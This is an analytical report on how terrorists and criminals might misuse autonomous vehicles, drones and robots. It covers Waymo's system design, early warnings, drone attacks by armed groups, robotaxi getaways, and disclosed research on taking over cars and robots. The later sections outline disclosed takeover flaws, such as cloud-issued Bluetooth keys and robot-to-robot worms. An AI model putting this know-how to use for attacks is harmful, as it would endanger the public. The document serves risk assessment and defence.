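# Terrorist Acquisition of Autonomous Vehicle and Robot Software, and the Misuse of Stolen AI Systems

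## What is the threat, and where did the concern come from?

Software can now steer cars, drones and robots without a human operator, and for more than a decade security analysts have worried that a terrorist or criminal group might misuse it. For example, a group that wanted to send a bomb to a government building in a driverless car could order a driverless taxi and leave the bomb on the back seat. It could also steal one of the taxis, break into the operator's network and send a car off its route, or copy the driving software and install it in its own van. This example is invented, as most early examples in this field were, and the four methods are less alike than they seem.

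The concern is that non-state actors could acquire and misuse deployed AI software. Non-state actors are groups or people who act without a government's authority, here mainly terrorists and criminals. Deployed AI software includes the trained models, code, maps, settings and keys that run a machine or service already in use. Misuse means using such a system against its purpose in a way that harms people, rights or property. The same concern applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which a group could also steal.

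### Inside a driverless taxi

A working driverless taxi depends on many things in different places, only some of them in the car, so its software is not a single thing that somebody could carry off on a disk. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is a useful example because it has published several accounts of its system. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which relayed a report by the news site Semafor.

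Waymo adds cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and computers to a car from an ordinary manufacturer. This hardware and the software on the computers form an automated driving system, which drives the car without a human driver under set conditions. Waymo (2020) identified three main components of the software in its safety report. Perception detects the objects around the car, classifies them and estimates their speed and heading. Behaviour prediction estimates where each object will go next. The planner then chooses the car's path, speed and lane, and the steering needed to follow that path.

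Those divisions have since blurred, because Waymo has moved to fewer and larger models. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component now fuses the sensor data for fast reactions, while a vision-language model, which handles images and text, interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead when the lane is clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path. A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as a strict final safeguard. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that other companies increasingly rely on "end-to-end" systems, in which one model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The article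 draws on an interview with a Waymo executive, so this is a competitor's view. If it is right, a thief could not steal the perception software from such a car without also taking the planning software.

Trained models consist largely of model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model on suitable hardware. If the files are stolen, the owner still has the original, may not notice that a copy exists, and cannot get the copy back. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and these models are called open-weight models. Waymo keeps its weights private. It first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. Someone who took a car apart would therefore find at most the student weights. Stealing the teacher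 weights would require access to the servers that store them.

Maps are a separate asset. Before Waymo's cars serve an area, the company builds a detailed three-dimensional map of it, down to kerbs, crosswalks and traffic lights. The cars find their position by matching their sensor data against the map. In 2020, Waymo wrote that its software would not create a route outside the mapped area and that passengers could not pick a destination outside it.

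The planner outputs only a path. A vehicle interface turns that path into commands and sends them over the car's internal network to the steering, brakes and motor. Waymo duplicates the critical wiring and runs a second computer in the background, ready to stop the car if the main one fails. A controlled stop is an example of a safe state, the condition a machine falls back to when something is wrong.

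Makers also hold secret numbers called keys, the most important of which is the signing key. Before a maker sends out new software, it uses this key to compute a signature from that exact software. The car holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, and it installs the software only if the check succeeds. If even one character of the software has changed, the check fails. This process, called code signing, lets a machine confirm that software comes from its maker and is unaltered. Secure boot applies the same check at start-up, so that the computer runs only software that passes.

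All of this depends on the signing key staying secret. A thief who steals the key can pass off altered software as the maker's on machines that other people own and trust, which is a different threat from using stolen weights to run a model. The maker can replace a stolen key, with some trouble, but can do very little about weights once they are stolen.

Much of the service runs on cloud servers that take bookings, send out updates and monitor the fleet. On its cybersecurity page, Waymo said that its design isolates the steering, brakes and onboard maps from the car's wireless connections, and that the car does not need a constant connection to drive safely.

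The last part is the remote assistance staff, who advise or direct a driverless vehicle from a distance when it is stuck. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Some work in the Philippines, and Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) described concern in Congress that such distant staff could pose a risk to national security. Senator Edward Markey had questioned the companies that month, and their answers differ. The trucking company Aurora built no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator into its system, according to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Tesla wrote to Markey that staff may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph, and told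 Markey that nobody had used it outside training. May Mobility gives its assistants no access to the driving controls, and requires digital certificates, another use of keys, on connections to its vehicles. These are the companies' own descriptions. If they are accurate, what an intruder could do through remote assistance depends a good deal on the company.

A drone has a smaller version of the same system. Flight-control software keeps it level, navigation software follows a route, a radio link connects it to a pilot, and the manufacturer's settings may keep it away from airports. A walking robot needs a controller that keeps its balance and turns an instruction such as "go to that door" into joint movements. It may take those instructions from a tablet or a server. Many drones and robots still depend on a person for most decisions, so they may contain much less autonomous software to steal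 than a self-driving taxi does.

### Hiring, stealing, taking over, copying

A group that hires or buys a machine needs money and an identity that satisfies the seller, but no technical skill. The software works as its maker intended, and the harm comes from what the customer puts inside the machine or where the customer sends it, so passwords and encryption do not prevent it. The useful defences look more like those of a van-hire firm: identity checks, payment records, cargo inspections and limits on where the machine will go.

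Stealing an autonomous vehicle takes the skills of a car thief, though making it drive takes more. Owners can track a missing vehicle, disable it and cut it off from the servers that give it trips and updates. But the thief has unlimited time alone with the hardware, so makers have reason to encrypt the weights and keys stored in it.

Takeover means gaining control of a working machine that belongs to someone else. An attacker needs a flaw in the software, a stolen login or a dishonest employee. Defenders use strong authentication, separate the wireless links from the controls, and design the machine to enter a safe state when commands look wrong. A takeover may be brief, since the owner can respond once somebody notices. Its particular danger is scale, because cars in one fleet share software and servers, and a flaw in one car may well exist in all of them.

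A group that copies the software can then reuse it, which means running it on a machine the group controls. The group needs engineers to get the software running on different hardware. Code signing does little to prevent this, because it protects the maker's cars, and a group that owns a van decides what the van's computer will check. The maker therefore has to stop the copy before it leaves, by tightly limiting who can reach the weights and setting alarms for unusual transfers.

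These routes can overlap. A stolen login might allow a takeover or give access to the weights, and a stolen car could be a source of software. It is still useful to distinguish the routes, because evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. A researcher who stops a car remotely has demonstrated a takeover, but has shown almost nothing about whether a terrorist could run that car's driving model in a different vehicle. The early warnings did not always make this distinction.

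### The warnings of 2014 to 2016

The first warning to reach a wide public came from the FBI in 2014. Agents in the Strategic Issues Group of its Directorate of Intelligence wrote an unclassified but restricted report on driverless cars, which the Guardian obtained through a public records request. The Irish Times also ran the Guardian's story, under the title *FBI warns driverless cars could be ‘lethal weapons’*. The agents wrote that autonomy would make a car "more of a potential lethal weapon". Under the heading "Multitasking", they noted that criminals would have their hands and eyes free, which suggested that suspects could shoot at pursuers from a self-driving getaway car.

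The self-driving car bomb, which people mostly remember the FBI report for, was the newspaper's guess at what the agents meant by a general phrase, and the newspaper introduced it with the word "presumably". The agents also expected benefits for the police, including easier surveillance and fewer crashes on the way to emergencies, and conceded that autonomous cars would struggle with evasive driving. Nothing in the published account points to a plot or an incident. The forecast seems to have been based on reasoning about a prototype, and the Google car of the time had a top speed of 25 mph. Critics objected at once. Techdirt's *FBI Thinks Driverless Cars Could Be Criminals' New Best Friends* (2014) called a driverless car an incredibly expensive way to deliver explosives.

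By October 2015, the driverless car bomb had become a subject in its own right. That month, the security writer Bruce Schneier linked to a discussion of it in *Autonomous Vehicles as Bombs* (Schneier, 2015), adding only that it was now time to think about solutions. Several of his readers argued that whatever stops a car bomb with a driver would stop one without. A commenter posting as Brad Templeton argued that because road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, a security rule that delays safer cars, or makes them less useful, could lead to more deaths than terrorism does. A ban on dropping passengers at the doors of buildings, for instance, would fall hardest on disabled people. Templeton's argument is relevant to every later proposal for controls, but the number of deaths a delay would cause depends on how much safer driverless cars are than human drivers, and in 2015 a large safety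 advantage was still only a hope.

*Threats of Driverless Vehicles* (June 2016), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, went further and called an attack in Singapore with a driverless car bomb plausible and "not a distant threat". Its author, Muhammad Faizal bin Abdul Rahman, had more evidence to draw on than the FBI agents had in 2014. Sky News had shown captured footage of what it described as an Islamic State test of a driverless car bomb in Syria, and a NATO official had called the experiments worrying. An FBI bulletin of March 2016 had noted that researchers could take control of cars through their wireless connections, though it recorded no real incident of this kind.

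The Islamic State car was a remote-controlled vehicle that the group modified itself, and the researchers had demonstrated a takeover of conventional cars. Neither case involved stolen driving software. The commentary combined them with a prediction that fully autonomous cars would be common by 2030. Rahman wrote "if confirmed" about the footage, but the evidence still supported only the much weaker conclusion that one group was interested in unmanned car bombs and that some cars were insecure.

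### The 2018 report and its cleaning robot

The most systematic of these forecasts was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), published in February 2018 after a workshop in Oxford the year before. Its 26 authors came from universities, AI companies and research institutes. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years. The report listed "terrorist repurposing of commercial AI systems" among the physical threats, meaning the harmful and unintended use of commercial products, such as using drones or autonomous vehicles to deliver explosives or cause crashes.

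"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" illustrates this kind of attack with a fictional incident report. A cleaning robot called SweepBot enters the underground car park of a ministry in Berlin at night. It is the same make as the ministry's own robots, and it follows two of them into a service lift. The next day it sweeps corridors and collects litter with the others until it visually detects the finance minister. It heads straight for her, and a hidden bomb kills her and wounds members of her staff. Investigators trace the robot to an office supply store in Potsdam but cannot trace the buyer, who paid cash.

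The attacker in the story buys the robot rather than stealing one or hacking the ministry, so better protection of the ministry's own robots would have made no difference. A check on which robots belonged in the building might have. The story doesn't explain how the robot could search for a particular politician. Cleaning robots aren't sold with that ability, so the buyer must have added software or altered what was there. Secure boot might have blocked the change, unless the maker had already provided a way to load faces into the robot.

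CleanSecure, another fictional robot in the same report, has such a feature. Jackie, an administrator, uploads photographs of a new employee so that the robot will not raise the alarm when he walks in. The maker guarantees that CleanSecure is hack-proof. Criminals use an AI system to work out from Jackie's online profile that she likes model trains, and use this to tempt her into opening an infected brochure. The brochure captures her username and password, which are then for sale to anyone who wants full access to the robot. Code signing offers little protection against a takeover that starts this way, because the intruder logs in with genuine credentials.

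Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might not be technically possible within five years. They argued for taking the physical scenarios seriously because sales of industrial robots had roughly doubled between 2010 and 2015, to 254,000 a year, and owners had registered more than 670,000 drones in the United States. The Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with drones, though people piloted them. Open-source code for face detection and navigation was easy to find.

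The remaining argument was that software and scientific findings spread quickly, while hardware is costly to reproduce. Other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within weeks. This was a fair description of published research, but the argument is much weaker for the private weights inside a company's product, which nobody can reproduce from a paper. The paper partly acknowledged this, noting that large trained systems held by big companies were expensive to build and might tempt malicious actors for that reason. Its stated forecast period ended in early 2023.

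## What have terrorists and criminals done with autonomous machines so far?

In the cases on record, people have been killed only with machines that had little autonomy, and the misuse of highly autonomous machines has been minor. The machines that terrorist groups have used needed much more from their operators than the SweepBot of the 2018 report, which finds its victim without help. One of the earliest, a car that the Islamic State tested in Syria, could do nothing by itself. Criminals have since obtained far more capable machines, including robotaxis, but have mostly used them for petty things, such as leaving the scene of a burglary.

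### A car with nobody in it

The footage that Rahman cited in 2016 came from an Islamic State training video, which Sky News had made public that January. According to Glon's *ISIS is testing a deadly remote-controlled car bomb that fools infrared sensors*, it showed members of the group's research arm testing a home-made remote-controlled car in a former equestrian centre near the group's headquarters in Raqqa. A dummy sat in the driver's seat so that soldiers would not notice the car was empty. Glon judged the technology relatively simple, made from parts that could be found in a junkyard, and far less advanced than the self-driving cars Google was then developing.

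On that description, the car had no software for perceiving the road or planning a path, and a person did both remotely. Sky News reported that the group made the video to teach followers abroad and saw the car as a substitute for suicide bombers in countries where it had trouble recruiting them. The video mentioned no specific target, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ISIS training videos*. The video is good evidence that the group tested the method and wanted to spread it, but it does not show an attack.

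In Iraq and Syria the group had plenty of drivers. *Car Bombs as Weapons of War* (Kaaman, 2019) traces how its car bombs developed between 2014 and 2019, and the typical vehicle it describes was driven by a suicide bomber. The group used more than 30 armoured car bombs to take the Iraqi city of Ramadi in May 2015, and claimed 50 such attacks in the first week of the battle of Mosul in October 2016. Many of the drivers did not know the area, so they studied satellite images or footage from a hobby drone beforehand. During the battle of Mosul, a small drone almost always followed the car to its target.

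So the group sent an unmanned aircraft along with a manned car. A person did the driving that software would now do, probably because a willing driver cost less than a remote-control system and could cope better with an unexpected roadblock. Bombers still die in their own vehicles, as in the November 2025 car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort, which killed the man whom Indian investigators named as the main perpetrator, according to Business Today's *UN links Delhi's Red Fort blast that killed 11 to AL Qaida's*. The article covers a UN monitoring report, which also noted that terrorists have asked chatbots about bomb-making and targets.

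### Drones with pilots

A commercial quadcopter has slightly more autonomy than the Raqqa car. Its flight-control software keeps it level, while a pilot decides where it goes and when it drops something. The Islamic State first killed with a drone in October 2016, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Two Kurdish soldiers were examining the aircraft when a bomb hidden inside it exploded. In January 2017 the group released a propaganda video with nearly a dozen clips of modified quadcopters dropping munitions with fair accuracy. Its drone operations peaked in scale that spring.

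In a modest sense, this was already misuse of deployed software. Anyone who buys a quadcopter also gets the software that keeps it in the air, which would otherwise take a skilled pilot. The group did not have to steal the software or break into anything.

Since then the practice has spread widely. ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence around the world, reports in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. It found such groups operating drones in at least 17 countries that year. The 469 groups include insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels. Because a single attack is enough for a group to be counted, the total is a reasonable measure of how many groups have tried drones but a poor measure of how much harm they do.

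Drone attacks by non-state groups are much more geographically concentrated than the groups themselves. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90 percent of the attacks in the Middle East and North Africa, where Hamas and the Houthis of Yemen have attracted most of the attention. Both groups have governed territory and had government-sized budgets, so we can infer little from their attacks about what a small cell could do.

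A more useful comparison may be the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and the area around Lake Chad. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analyses 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. The first took place in central Mali, where JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, dropped home-made bombs on a militia camp. JNIM carried out similar attacks in Burkina Faso from January 2024 and reached Togo in April 2025. The Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg separatist movement in northern Mali, began drone attacks about ten months after JNIM but advanced faster. About 69 percent of the incidents were strikes on fixed positions such as bases and militia camps. Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten incidents.

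The attack in this record that sounds most like autonomous warfare happened on 11 March 2026, when the Azawad Liberation Front sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at the airport in Gao, Mali. A Russian air-defence system intercepted most of the first wave but failed against the second. Press reports called this a swarm, as do Lyammouri and Milnes, who explain their use of the term. The attack fits the lowest tier of the US Government Accountability Office's scheme, in which a ground station or a single drone controls all the others. It does not meet the definitions used by NATO or the US Department of Homeland Security, which require the aircraft to be autonomous and to communicate with one another in flight. Launching many drones together was enough to get past the defences, and the separatists did not need software that could pick targets or coordinate the aircraft.

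The improvement in the Sahel has been largely in operators' skill. Lyammouri and Milnes classed about 71 percent of the drone operators in 2024 as basic, but only 43 percent in 2025. They also concluded from a simulation that a shortage of drones probably holds these groups back more than a shortage of capability does. If so, more ordinary quadcopters would currently help them more than better software would. That conclusion is an informed guess, because the simulation combined the 245 incidents with training data from Ukraine. Progress has also been uneven. JNIM, which carries out the most attacks, had shown no new capability for more than a year and relied increasingly on dropping bombs from reusable drones.

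United Nations officials repeatedly raised terrorist use of drones in 2026. In February the head of the Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate said it had become a priority for many member states, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026). In August another official told the Council that Islamic State West Africa Province, the most active branch of the Islamic State, was increasingly able to acquire and use commercial drones, according to The National's *ISIS remains serious threat despite years of global counterterrorism, UN warns* (2026). In November the UN gave a similar warning about the Afghan branch, according to Rahmati's *UN Warns ISIS-K Is Rebuilding Capabilities and Acquiring Drones* (2026).

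The data are consistent with these warnings, but the numbers can be small. After an attack on the airport at Niamey, the capital of Niger, in January 2026, ACLED had attributed 16 drone incidents since 2024 to the West Africa branch, more than to any other Islamic State affiliate in Africa. Ten were attacks, and in the other six the group was scouting or gathering intelligence. In the Niamey attack, fighters from the Sahel branch arrived on motorcycles and fired mortars, but Lyammouri and Milnes found that sources disagree about whether the group's drones struck anything or were used only for surveillance. ACLED's comment, which began "If a drone was used", left open whether the attack involved a drone at all.

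Criminal groups in Latin America have probably carried out many more drone attacks than that. The Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that NCITE, an American terrorism research centre, attributed 221 incidents with weaponized drones in Mexico between 2021 and 2025 to cartels and other criminal groups. Of these, 27 were deadly, killing 77 people in total. Most incidents took place in central Mexico, especially in Michoacán and Guerrero, though they have spread towards the US border.

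Drone attacks have risen more steeply in Colombia, though counts differ widely by source. The defence ministry recorded none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, while ACLED recorded 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The number of municipalities with attacks rose from 12 to 41. Most of the attacks targeted police, army patrols and rival armed groups.

None of this has required special access to advanced technology. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines how armed groups in Myanmar build and modify drones. It attributes the rapid spread of drones there to commercial parts, open-source knowledge, improvised workshops and loose networks in which groups share what they have learned.

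Attacks of this kind are much rarer in countries at peace, but US authorities say they stopped one in June 2026. According to sUAS News' *FBI thwarts multi-drone terror plot targeting Trump’s White House UFC event* (2026), officers arrested at least five people over an alleged plan to hit buildings near the White House with explosive drones during a martial arts event and force about 4,300 spectators to evacuate. The plan reportedly also involved snipers. The event went ahead without incident. Much of the detail came from anonymous officials, and no court had yet tested the allegations.

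### Fifteen crop-sprayers in New Jersey

Agricultural drones are more autonomous, because they can follow a programmed route by GPS and spray as they go. On 24 March 2026 somebody stole 15 Ceres Air C31 drones from CAC International, a shipping company in Harrison, New Jersey. Each can spread 31 gallons of liquid over 15 acres in eight minutes, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Stolen NJ crop-dusting drones recovered*, and together they were worth about $870,000. The authorities worried that a thief could load them with something more dangerous than pesticide.

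The New Jersey State Police recovered all 15 drones on 27 April at a warehouse in Dover, nearly 30 miles away. Workers there told the TV station WABC that somebody had dropped the drones off on the day of the theft and that they had apparently sat there since. According to WABC's *15 stolen agricultural drones recovered at NJ warehouse* (2026), a person at the warehouse called the police after reports that the FBI was looking for the drones.

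The theft seems to have been an ordinary cargo fraud. A delivery driver showed a false bill of lading, the document that entitles a carrier to collect goods, and the company handed over the drones. Fox News' *Stolen chemical-dispersing drones could have facilitated 'action against the homeland'* credits this detail to The High Side, a newsletter. The police announced no arrests when they recovered the drones and gave no motive. Vincent Martinez, a former counterterrorism official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Fox News that the open question was whether the thieves wanted "a quick buck" or meant to attack the country. None of these reports contains evidence of a terrorist purpose. The drones were left untouched in a commercial warehouse for 34 days, which fits a resale scheme better than an imminent attack but does not prove that the thieves planned to resell them.

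It is also unclear whether the thieves could have flown the drones. Ceres Air told Fox News that nobody can operate its drones without authorization, because they need secure activation, the company can lock them remotely, and the batteries travel separately. Martinez said that a person with enough technical knowledge could break into almost any drone. Neither gave evidence that would settle the question, and the thieves apparently never tried to fly them. The company also credited its tracking and support network for the quick recovery. That is hard to reconcile with WABC's account, in which the drones turned up after more than a month because somebody at the warehouse recognized them and called.

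### Robotaxis as getaway cars

Robotaxis are the most autonomous machines that criminals are known to have used. In each case below, the offender, or somebody whose account the offender was using, simply ordered a ride.

In the earliest case, in January 2025, two people stole goods from a Ralphs grocery store in Los Angeles shortly before 10 p.m., and security guards confronted them. One ran and the guards caught him. The other ordered a Waymo driverless taxi. Police chased the car, which detected their sirens and pulled over a few miles away, where they arrested the passenger, NBC Los Angeles reported. A 2014 FBI report had conceded that driverless cars would be bad at evasive driving.

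One night in January 2026, a burglar in San Francisco used a Waymo robotaxi as his getaway car. It dropped him off at Hot 8 Yoga, a studio in the Marina district, and waited outside while he broke in. He came out in under three minutes with an armful of activewear, put it in the boot and rode away. Nearly six months later the police had made no arrest, according to Cassidy's *Waymo getaway a likely S.F. first* in the San Francisco Chronicle. The detective, Sergeant Tim Faye, had expected a robotaxi to make the case easier, since the car has 29 cameras and a customer needs an account with a credit card.

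The police obtained a search warrant in April, and Waymo gave them the details of the account that had ordered the ride, but these did not lead to a suspect. By then the company no longer had any footage from inside the car, and the footage from the outside cameras, with faces blurred for privacy, did not help either. Faye told Cassidy that criminals in general often order services with stolen information or a prepaid phone. Paul (2026), in *Police can’t find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo*, went further than the detective and presented it as nearly certain that the burglar had done this.

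Robotaxi cameras can still help investigators. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* describes how the Los Angeles police obtained Waymo footage of a hit-and-run by a human driver and published it to ask for the public's help. In San Francisco, about three months passed between the burglary and the warrant, and Waymo does not disclose how long it keeps recordings, so a faster request might have found the interior footage still there. For a serious attack, the police would presumably ask within hours. The customer account is the more troubling weakness, because identity checks are one of the few defences against misuse by a paying customer, and a credit card number turned out to be a weak check.

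In a third case, the company intervened during the trip. On 6 July 2026 a Waymo employee called the police in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, about two passengers who appeared on the car's interior camera to be drunk and firing a gun out of the window. The employee said the pair were passing around a black firearm with a visible recoil and hiding it from passers-by. According to the police account in Fox LA's *Teens detained in California after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns in Waymo* (2026), Waymo told the passengers that the car was having problems, and the car stopped in a shopping-centre car park. About half a dozen officers ordered the passengers out. The passengers were two 15-year-old boys with an open container of alcohol and a toy gun that shoots soft water beads. The police handed them over to their parents.

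Ding (2026) reported in *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* for the Associated Press that the company had forced the car into the car park remotely. A police spokesperson told Ding that the boys were not locked in and could have left at any time. Exactly what the staff did is not public. Waymo's claim that its remote staff advise the car and do not drive it could still be true, because an instruction to pull over at a certain place would leave the steering to the car. The ability to redirect a moving car would be useful to a hijacker even without control of the steering.

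The 2014 report suggested that suspects might shoot at pursuers from a self-driving car, since their hands would be free. The San Mateo case was a harmless version of that, and it ended quickly because a staff member was watching. But the police responded to a suspected gun when the passengers were children with a toy, which could have gone badly. Some commenters on the police department's post about the incident were concerned about surveillance or questioned whether the company should have delivered its customers to the police. Waymo's published policy is that support staff occasionally view live video in urgent circumstances, but the company did not tell Ding how it became aware of the boys. If a passenger has to do something conspicuous before anyone looks, a quiet passenger with a dangerous suitcase might go unnoticed.

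### Has anyone attacked with a hijacked car or stolen driving software?

The accounts, which come from news outlets, conflict researchers and the UN, include no such attack. They also include no case of a terrorist sending a bomb in a hired robotaxi, which would need no hacking. Nobody compiled these accounts by searching court files or company incident reports for hijackings, so they may have missed a case.

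A theft would be easier to miss than an attack. If somebody took over a driverless car and killed people with it, investigators would examine the car and the story would be very hard to suppress. If somebody tried to break into a fleet and failed, the company might be the only one that knew, and a theft of model weights might leave no trace. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that no major attack of this kind has occurred, but weak evidence that nobody has copied the software.

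It is an even weaker guide to the future, because there have been so few cars. Waymo had about 3,000 in February 2026 and 4,000 in October. If attacks on a fleet of that size happened at random, at an average rate of three a year, the chance of a year with none would be e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5 percent. One year without an attack is therefore only just enough to rule out a rate of three a year with 95 percent confidence, and it cannot rule out one or two. If the risk grew in proportion to the number of cars, three attacks a year for 3,500 cars would become about 17 a year for the 20,000 that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027. These are upper limits, and nothing suggests that the true rate is near them. Including earlier years and other companies' fleets would lower them somewhat. Attackers also choose when to attack, so the real risk need not follow the number of cars.

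Cassidy attributed the small number of robotaxi getaways partly to the service being allowed in only a handful of large American cities. The groups responsible for most of the violence described above operate in places like northern Mali, north-eastern Nigeria and Yemen, which have no robotaxis, so their failure to use one is very little evidence of what they would do if they could.

The record so far counts against the more urgent early warnings. In 2016 Rahman called a driverless car bomb in Singapore "not a distant threat", but ten years later the groups with the most experience of unmanned weapons are still buying cheap drones and training people to fly them. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, likewise expects that AI in general will not transform terrorism overnight and is more likely to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier. Other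 analysts are more worried. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* that, on the eve of the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, some argued that the jihadi movement could no longer mount an operation as sophisticated as those attacks, but that advanced technology now posed equally dangerous terrorist threats.

The history of drones partly supports both views. Almost seven years passed between the Islamic State's first drone killing in Iraq and the first documented drone strike by an armed group in the Sahel, even though commercial quadcopters were on sale throughout. Lyammouri and Milnes found that once drone strikes were established there, the delay before one group adopted another's new capability fell to as little as two months.

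## Can an outsider take control of a working vehicle or robot?

Security researchers have taken control of many working machines from outside, but the degree of control varied widely. On some cars they could only unlock the doors and locate the car, while on several walking robots they could do almost anything the owner could. No terrorist or criminal is known to have hijacked a driverless car, so the best evidence on whether it is possible comes from this research. The researchers usually test machines they own and report their findings to the maker.

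### From a Jeep's brakes to a Kia's locks

In July 2015 two American researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took over a Jeep Cherokee on a highway in St. Louis. Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired magazine who had agreed to the test, was driving. The researchers worked from Miller's house, about ten miles away, and reached the Jeep through its entertainment system's mobile connection. They turned up the radio and ran the wipers, then disabled the transmission, which slowed the Jeep to a crawl in traffic. Later, in an empty lot, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only in reverse gear at low speed.

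The mobile network would have let the researchers reach a vulnerable car almost anywhere in the United States, not just one ten miles away. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles with the affected equipment, and the network operator blocked the connection the researchers had used. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no injuries or accidents from the flaw. A year later, Miller and Valasek turned a Jeep's steering wheel at speed using a laptop plugged into the car, a much smaller risk because an attacker would first have to get inside.

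Several of the main findings since then have concerned carmakers' websites. In September 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers disclosed that weak access controls on a Kia site had let them send commands to millions of cars over the internet, using only a number plate. They could locate, unlock and start a car and sound its horn, but could not steer or brake it. Kia had fixed the flaw the month before. In January 2025 Curry and Shubham Shah described a similar weakness in a website for Subaru's staff. It gave them the same kind of control over connected Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan, and access to a year of each car's location history. Subaru fixed it within a day of their report.

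A thief or stalker could do a lot with that, but a terrorist using the car as a weapon would still need someone in the driving seat. In April 2025, researchers from the security company PCAutomotive came closer to taking over the driving itself. They showed that they could operate the doors, mirrors and lights of a 2020 Nissan Leaf, and turn its steering wheel while it was moving. They first had to be within Bluetooth range, but could then keep their access over the mobile network. Nissan declined to disclose its countermeasures.

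All of these were cars with human drivers, and it is not obvious whether a driverless taxi would be easier or harder to take over. An ordinary car's software can turn the wheel only for functions the maker has built in, such as parking assistance, which is why Miller and Valasek's control was so limited. In a driverless taxi, the software steers at every speed. On the other hand, the operator watches its fleet and has more to lose, and Waymo says its design keeps the steering and brakes separate from the wireless connections. None of the best-known demonstrations involved taking over a working robotaxi, so that design has had little public testing.

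### Full command of walking robots

In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain full control of the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Both gave Laflamme the highest level of access to the computer that runs the robot's motors, camera and speaker. One attack started from the robot's local network, and the other started over Bluetooth, without the pairing step that normally links two devices. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian report, the flaws affect software versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and Laflamme reproduced them on four robots.

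The Bluetooth attack also needed a secret key, which should have kept strangers out. But Unitree's cloud service gave the key for any robot to anyone with a Unitree account, because it did not check who owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The official record, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, classes the flaw as missing authentication and describes an attacker who needs no credentials. This is a somewhat stronger claim than The Hacker News', in which the attacker needed the key but could easily get it.

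Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. Since then an attacker has needed either an account linked to that robot or a key obtained earlier. The remaining flaws were in the robot's own software, and at the end of August The Hacker News could not confirm that a repaired version existed. By December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) had reported that Unitree released new software on 1 September. The update is said to block the attack, though Laflamme had not verified this.

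Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range without further help. A program that spreads this way is called a worm. The test involved two robots in one room, and Unitree's July fix stops that version of the worm. The test shows that such a worm can work, but it is a poor guide to how far one would spread, since most humanoid robots are not usually within a few metres of another.

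This was the second finding of its kind in a year. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that gave attackers full control of four Unitree models, two humanoids and two four-legged robots. An attack using the flaw could also spread from robot to robot. IEEE's robotics society described it in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The flaw was in the feature for setting up the robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, and Laflamme's Bluetooth attack used the same feature eleven months later. Fixing one flaw in a badly designed feature may well leave others in place.

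Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Its main weakness was that its control system did not require a login, a flaw reported in INCIBE's advisory of 27 July, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026). Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and trigger the emergency stop. A second flaw let an intruder join a session unnoticed while the real operator was connected. A third let an intruder on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

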